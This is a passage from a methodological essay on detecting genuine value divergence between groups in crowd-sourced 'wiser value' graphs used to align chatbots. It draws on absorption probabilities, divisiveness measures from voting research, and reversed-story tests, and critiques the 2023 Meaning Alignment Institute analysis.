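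Both sides could accept a vague balancing card too easily, because each can read its own value into it. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar objection to Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public vote on principles for a chatbot. One resulting principle was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Researchers can test a balancing card for this problem by asking both sides to rate the same answers by how well each one follows the card. If the two sides give opposite ratings, they have agreed on the wording but not on a value.

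A failed search is stronger evidence of real divergence when more effort went into it. Twenty failed proposals from people on both sides would be fairly good evidence, while a single failed proposal from a researcher would be very weak evidence.

### Draw a graph for each group

A pooled graph can hide divergence completely. In the earlier example, 60% of people order three values A, B, C and the other 40% order them C, B, A. The majority graph has one endpoint and no cycle, but separate graphs would end at C for the larger group and at A for the smaller one. Separate graphs can also show that a cycle comes from pooling groups with different endpoints. Condorcet's three groups produce a cycle together, but each group's own graph has a single endpoint, different from those of the other two.

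Separate graphs for each group need many more votes. If two equal groups shared the 2023 study's 15 votes per arrow, each would have seven or eight. Seven people drawn at random from an evenly split group would vote at least 5–2 one way or the other 45% of the time. Graphs of small groups also have more missing arrows, which create false endpoints. Researchers should compare the groups only on links that both judged in reasonable numbers.

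They also have to choose the groups. Party, religion and age are obvious candidates, but the most important division may not match any of them. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the split that divides people most over one item, if everyone has ranked every item. The algorithm sorts people by how high they rank the item, then tries splitting the list at each point. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) presents tools for finding voting blocs from partial rankings.

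A search for the most divisive split will find one even in random answers. To guard against this, researchers can use some of each person's answers to form the groups and the rest to compare the groups. The 2023 study has only three answers per person, which is too few for this.

### Work out where each group's starting values lead

Two groups can also reach different endpoints on the same graph because they start from different values. Absorption probabilities measure this by giving the chance that a random walk from a given value ends in each terminal component.

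Let the matrix Q contain the chances of stepping from one value outside the terminal components to another, and let R contain the chances of stepping from these values straight into each terminal component. (The matrices have nothing to do with the values Q and R in the example.) A walk either enters a terminal component on its first step or moves to another outside value and continues from there. If F is the matrix of absorption probabilities, then

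```
F = R + QF
(I - Q)F = R
F = (I - Q)⁻¹ R
```

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because every outside value has a path to a terminal component, so a walk can't stay outside forever. Avrachenkov and colleagues use the same product, with different letters, in their formula for PageRank as the damping factor approaches 1. They average over the whole graph, whereas a comparison of groups averages over each group's starting values.

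The inverse accounts for walks that take several steps or go around a loop. Suppose X points to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X, but Y also points to an endpoint V and Z to an endpoint W. Let *y* be the chance of reaching V from Y. Half the walks from Y go to V and half go to Z. From Z, half go to W and the other half return to Y through X. So *y* = 1/2 + *y*/4, which gives *y* = 2/3. A walk from X always goes to Y first, so it also has a two-thirds chance of ending at V.

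If we add a value G to the eight-value example, with arrows to both S and A, every outside value is one step from a terminal component, so Q contains only zeros and F equals R.

| Starting value | Chance of ending at S | Chance of ending in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 100% | 0% |
| G | 50% | 50% |
| T | 0% | 100% |

A group with one person each at P, Q and G reaches S 83% of the time, the average of 100%, 100% and 50%. A group with one person each at T and G reaches S 25% of the time. The gap is 58 percentage points.

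Both groups share one graph, so the gap between them, though it looks like a deep division, doesn't come from disagreement about any arrow. The gap also depends on the missing comparison between the endpoints. If people judged A wiser than S, every walk would end in the loop and the gap would be zero.

Chance could explain the gap too. There are ten ways to divide these five people into a group of three and a group of two, and three of them give a gap of at least 58 points. With a larger sample, a computer can shuffle the group labels thousands of times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one.

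The gap is even weaker evidence of disagreement if each group judged different links. Suppose everyone in both groups would accept a move from P, Q, T or G to either S or A. The software shows each person one story that starts from their own value and ends at S for the first group or A for the second. The votes produce the arrows in the example and a gap of 58 points, even though all five people agree. If everyone had judged all eight moves, both groups would reach S half the time. The 2023 study chose stories by closeness to each participant's own value, so a gap between groups in its data could arise in a similar way.

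*Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015) uses a related measure. Random walks start on either side of a controversy and stop when they reach a point with many connections. The score compares how often walks stay on their own side with how often they cross to the other. The two sides can't overlap there, but groups of participants can share a starting value such as G.

### Republicans and Democrats in the 2023 study

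The only published evidence from 2023 about which values different groups judged wiser comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute. The institute looked for values that a Republican and a Democrat each judged wiser than their own, and it marks these shared values in blue in its online graph.

The search shows that people from opposing parties can agree on an upgrade, but it doesn't show how common such agreement was. Each case needs only one person from each party, so a few popular values can produce many cases. If four Republicans and four Democrats judged the same value wiser than their own, those eight people could account for 16 cases.

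The query also didn't count disagreements. If participants accepted 80% of stories regardless of content, a Republican and a Democrat who each read a story ending at Z would both accept it 64% of the time. A fairer analysis would also count pairs in which one person accepted the move to Z and the other rejected it. It would compare pairs from different parties with pairs from the same party to see whether party made a difference.

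Since the search covers only single steps, the parties could still disagree about what is wiser than Z. Separate graphs for Republicans and Democrats would help to settle this, but the institute hasn't published them.

Klingefjord and colleagues write in an appendix that participants endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89% of cases, but in the main text they describe the 89% as participants who thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. The appendix's claim would be stronger evidence of convergence, because people can think a result is fair without agreeing with it, as losing voters often do.

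### Measures of divisiveness

Voting researchers measure how much an option divides people, most simply by comparing its success in two groups. In the French experiment, Navarrete and colleagues found that a proposal to leave the Schengen agreements and restore border controls won 65% of its comparisons among right-wing participants but 27% among left-wing ones. Political orientation divided participants more than sex, age, education or location did. The participants were volunteers, mostly left-leaning and highly educated, and 72% were men, so the results don't describe French voters in general.

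Navarrete and colleagues also propose a measure of divisiveness that doesn't require any information about groups. They pair a proposal with each of the others in turn. Each pair splits participants into those who prefer the proposal and those who prefer the alternative, and the researchers compare the proposal's win rate in the two groups. The proposal's divisiveness is the average difference across all pairs. The same calculation could identify divisive value cards without data on participants' politics.

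But a score above zero doesn't by itself mean that people are split into camps. If all six orders of three options are equally common, each option scores 67%, because people who rank an option above one rival are more likely to rank it above the other too. Counting the six orders gives this baseline of 67%, not the 50% given by Colley and colleagues' formula. With many options, the baseline is about 33%. The most divisive of the 120 French proposals, for an assembly to create a new constitution, scored 54%, which is less striking when the baseline is 33% rather than zero.

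The measure also needs a lot of data. Navarrete and colleagues needed about 300,000 preferences to rank the French proposals by divisiveness as reliably as they could rank them by popularity with 40,000. In one set of simulations with more than ten items, Colley and colleagues found that deleting 10% to 20% of the comparisons reduced the correlation with the full ranking of divisiveness to below 0.5. In the 2023 study, using one of a person's answers to place them in a group would leave only two for measuring how the groups differ.

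Another choice is how much a small minority should count. In an example from Colley and colleagues, one person out of ten reverses everyone else's ranking of two items, while two other items split the ten people evenly. The items with the lone dissenter are the most divisive if the measure ignores group size, but the evenly split items are more divisive if it weights groups by size. Weighting by size seems better for finding real divergence, since one unusual answer may be a mistake.

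*Selecting the Most Conflicting Pair of Candidates* (Delemazure, Janeczko and colleagues, 2024) measures conflict between two options, which is closer to the problem of two endpoints. Conflict is greatest when people split evenly over which option is better and rank the two far apart. A vote on whether S is wiser than A measures only the split, because someone who thinks S is slightly wiser gives the same answer as someone who thinks A is harmful.

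There may be no ideal measure of divisiveness. Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, proves that several mild requirements contradict one another. Suppose half of the people rank three proposals *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. Everyone puts *b* in the middle, so only *a* and *c* should be among the most divisive. But *b* is next to *a* in every ranking, so the two count as near-copies, and a rule that treats near-copies alike would have to include *b* too. This matters for value cards because many of them are similar.

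Endriss also shows with an example why groups need to be compared with each other. If six people all rank a proposal first and six others all rank it last, neither group disagrees internally, but together they are as divided as possible. For cases with more than two opposing groups, *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) lists better measures as future work. For now, the existing measures are more useful for choosing which endpoints to examine than for deciding whether people really diverge.

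### Read the stories in reverse

A language model can make almost any change of values sound like progress. For example, it could reverse the 2023 study's story about discipline and curiosity by describing a parent who always followed her son's interests, watched him abandon one project after another, and then realized that a routine would let him become good at something he loves. If participants accept both stories, their votes show that the stories are persuasive, not that either value is wiser.

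The table shows three possible results for a move from X to Y when each version goes to a random half of the participants, assuming everyone answers either "wiser" or "less wise".

| Original story, X to Y: "wiser" | Reversed story, Y to X: "wiser" | Estimated support for Y | Effect of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | None |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

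If both stories are equally persuasive, their effect is the average of the two percentages, minus 50. Subtracting that effect from the 80% gives the estimated support for Y. With only the original story, all three results would look like the same strong arrow.

Researchers should also look at each group's results separately. One group might accept the original story and reject its reverse, while another accepts both. If researchers tested only the original story, the groups would seem to agree, although only the first has a clear view about the direction.

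Wording can also create false splits. If a model writes about a religious value in the style of a sermon and a secular one in the style of a therapist, religious and secular participants may react to the style rather than the values. Reversing the story won't necessarily reveal this, because the same style may appear in both versions. Researchers would need several versions of each story, some written by people from each group. If the split appears with only one version, the wording is the likely cause.

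Language models may be least reliable on the links where these problems matter most. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' moral judgments with people's on 1,618 real-world dilemmas. The models matched people's judgments only when people strongly agreed, and did much worse when they disagreed. The study didn't include stories about changing values, but a model that misjudges how people divide over a dilemma may also misjudge what each side would find convincing.

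### From a sign in the graph to a response

The last column of the table assumes that the pattern remains after the test.

| Sign | Likely causes | Deciding test | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal loop | Chance, pooled contexts, wrongly merged cards, different voters on each link, a changing standard of comparison, or three or more camps | Have one random panel judge every link in a single context, then draw a graph for each group | Report the whole loop and look for a value above it. If there are real camps, consider a vote or separate models |
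| Fork | A missing comparison, two compatible lessons, or rival routes | Compare the endpoints directly, with "unrelated" as a possible answer | Use both values if they are compatible. Otherwise, report both and who supports each |
| Island | No story connecting the two parts, or different concerns | Compare the endpoints directly, then look for a balancing value | Don't rank one endpoint above the other. Let the model draw on both if their answers are compatible |
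| Contested link | Slips, persuasive wording, different situations in mind, or two camps | Use original and reversed stories, and count the votes by group | Leave out the arrow but publish the votes |
| Endpoint that depends on the group | Different starting values, different links judged, small samples, or real divergence | Have both groups judge the same links, including the endpoints and possible balancing values | Publish each group's endpoint, and leave the choice to a vote, a negotiation or separate models |
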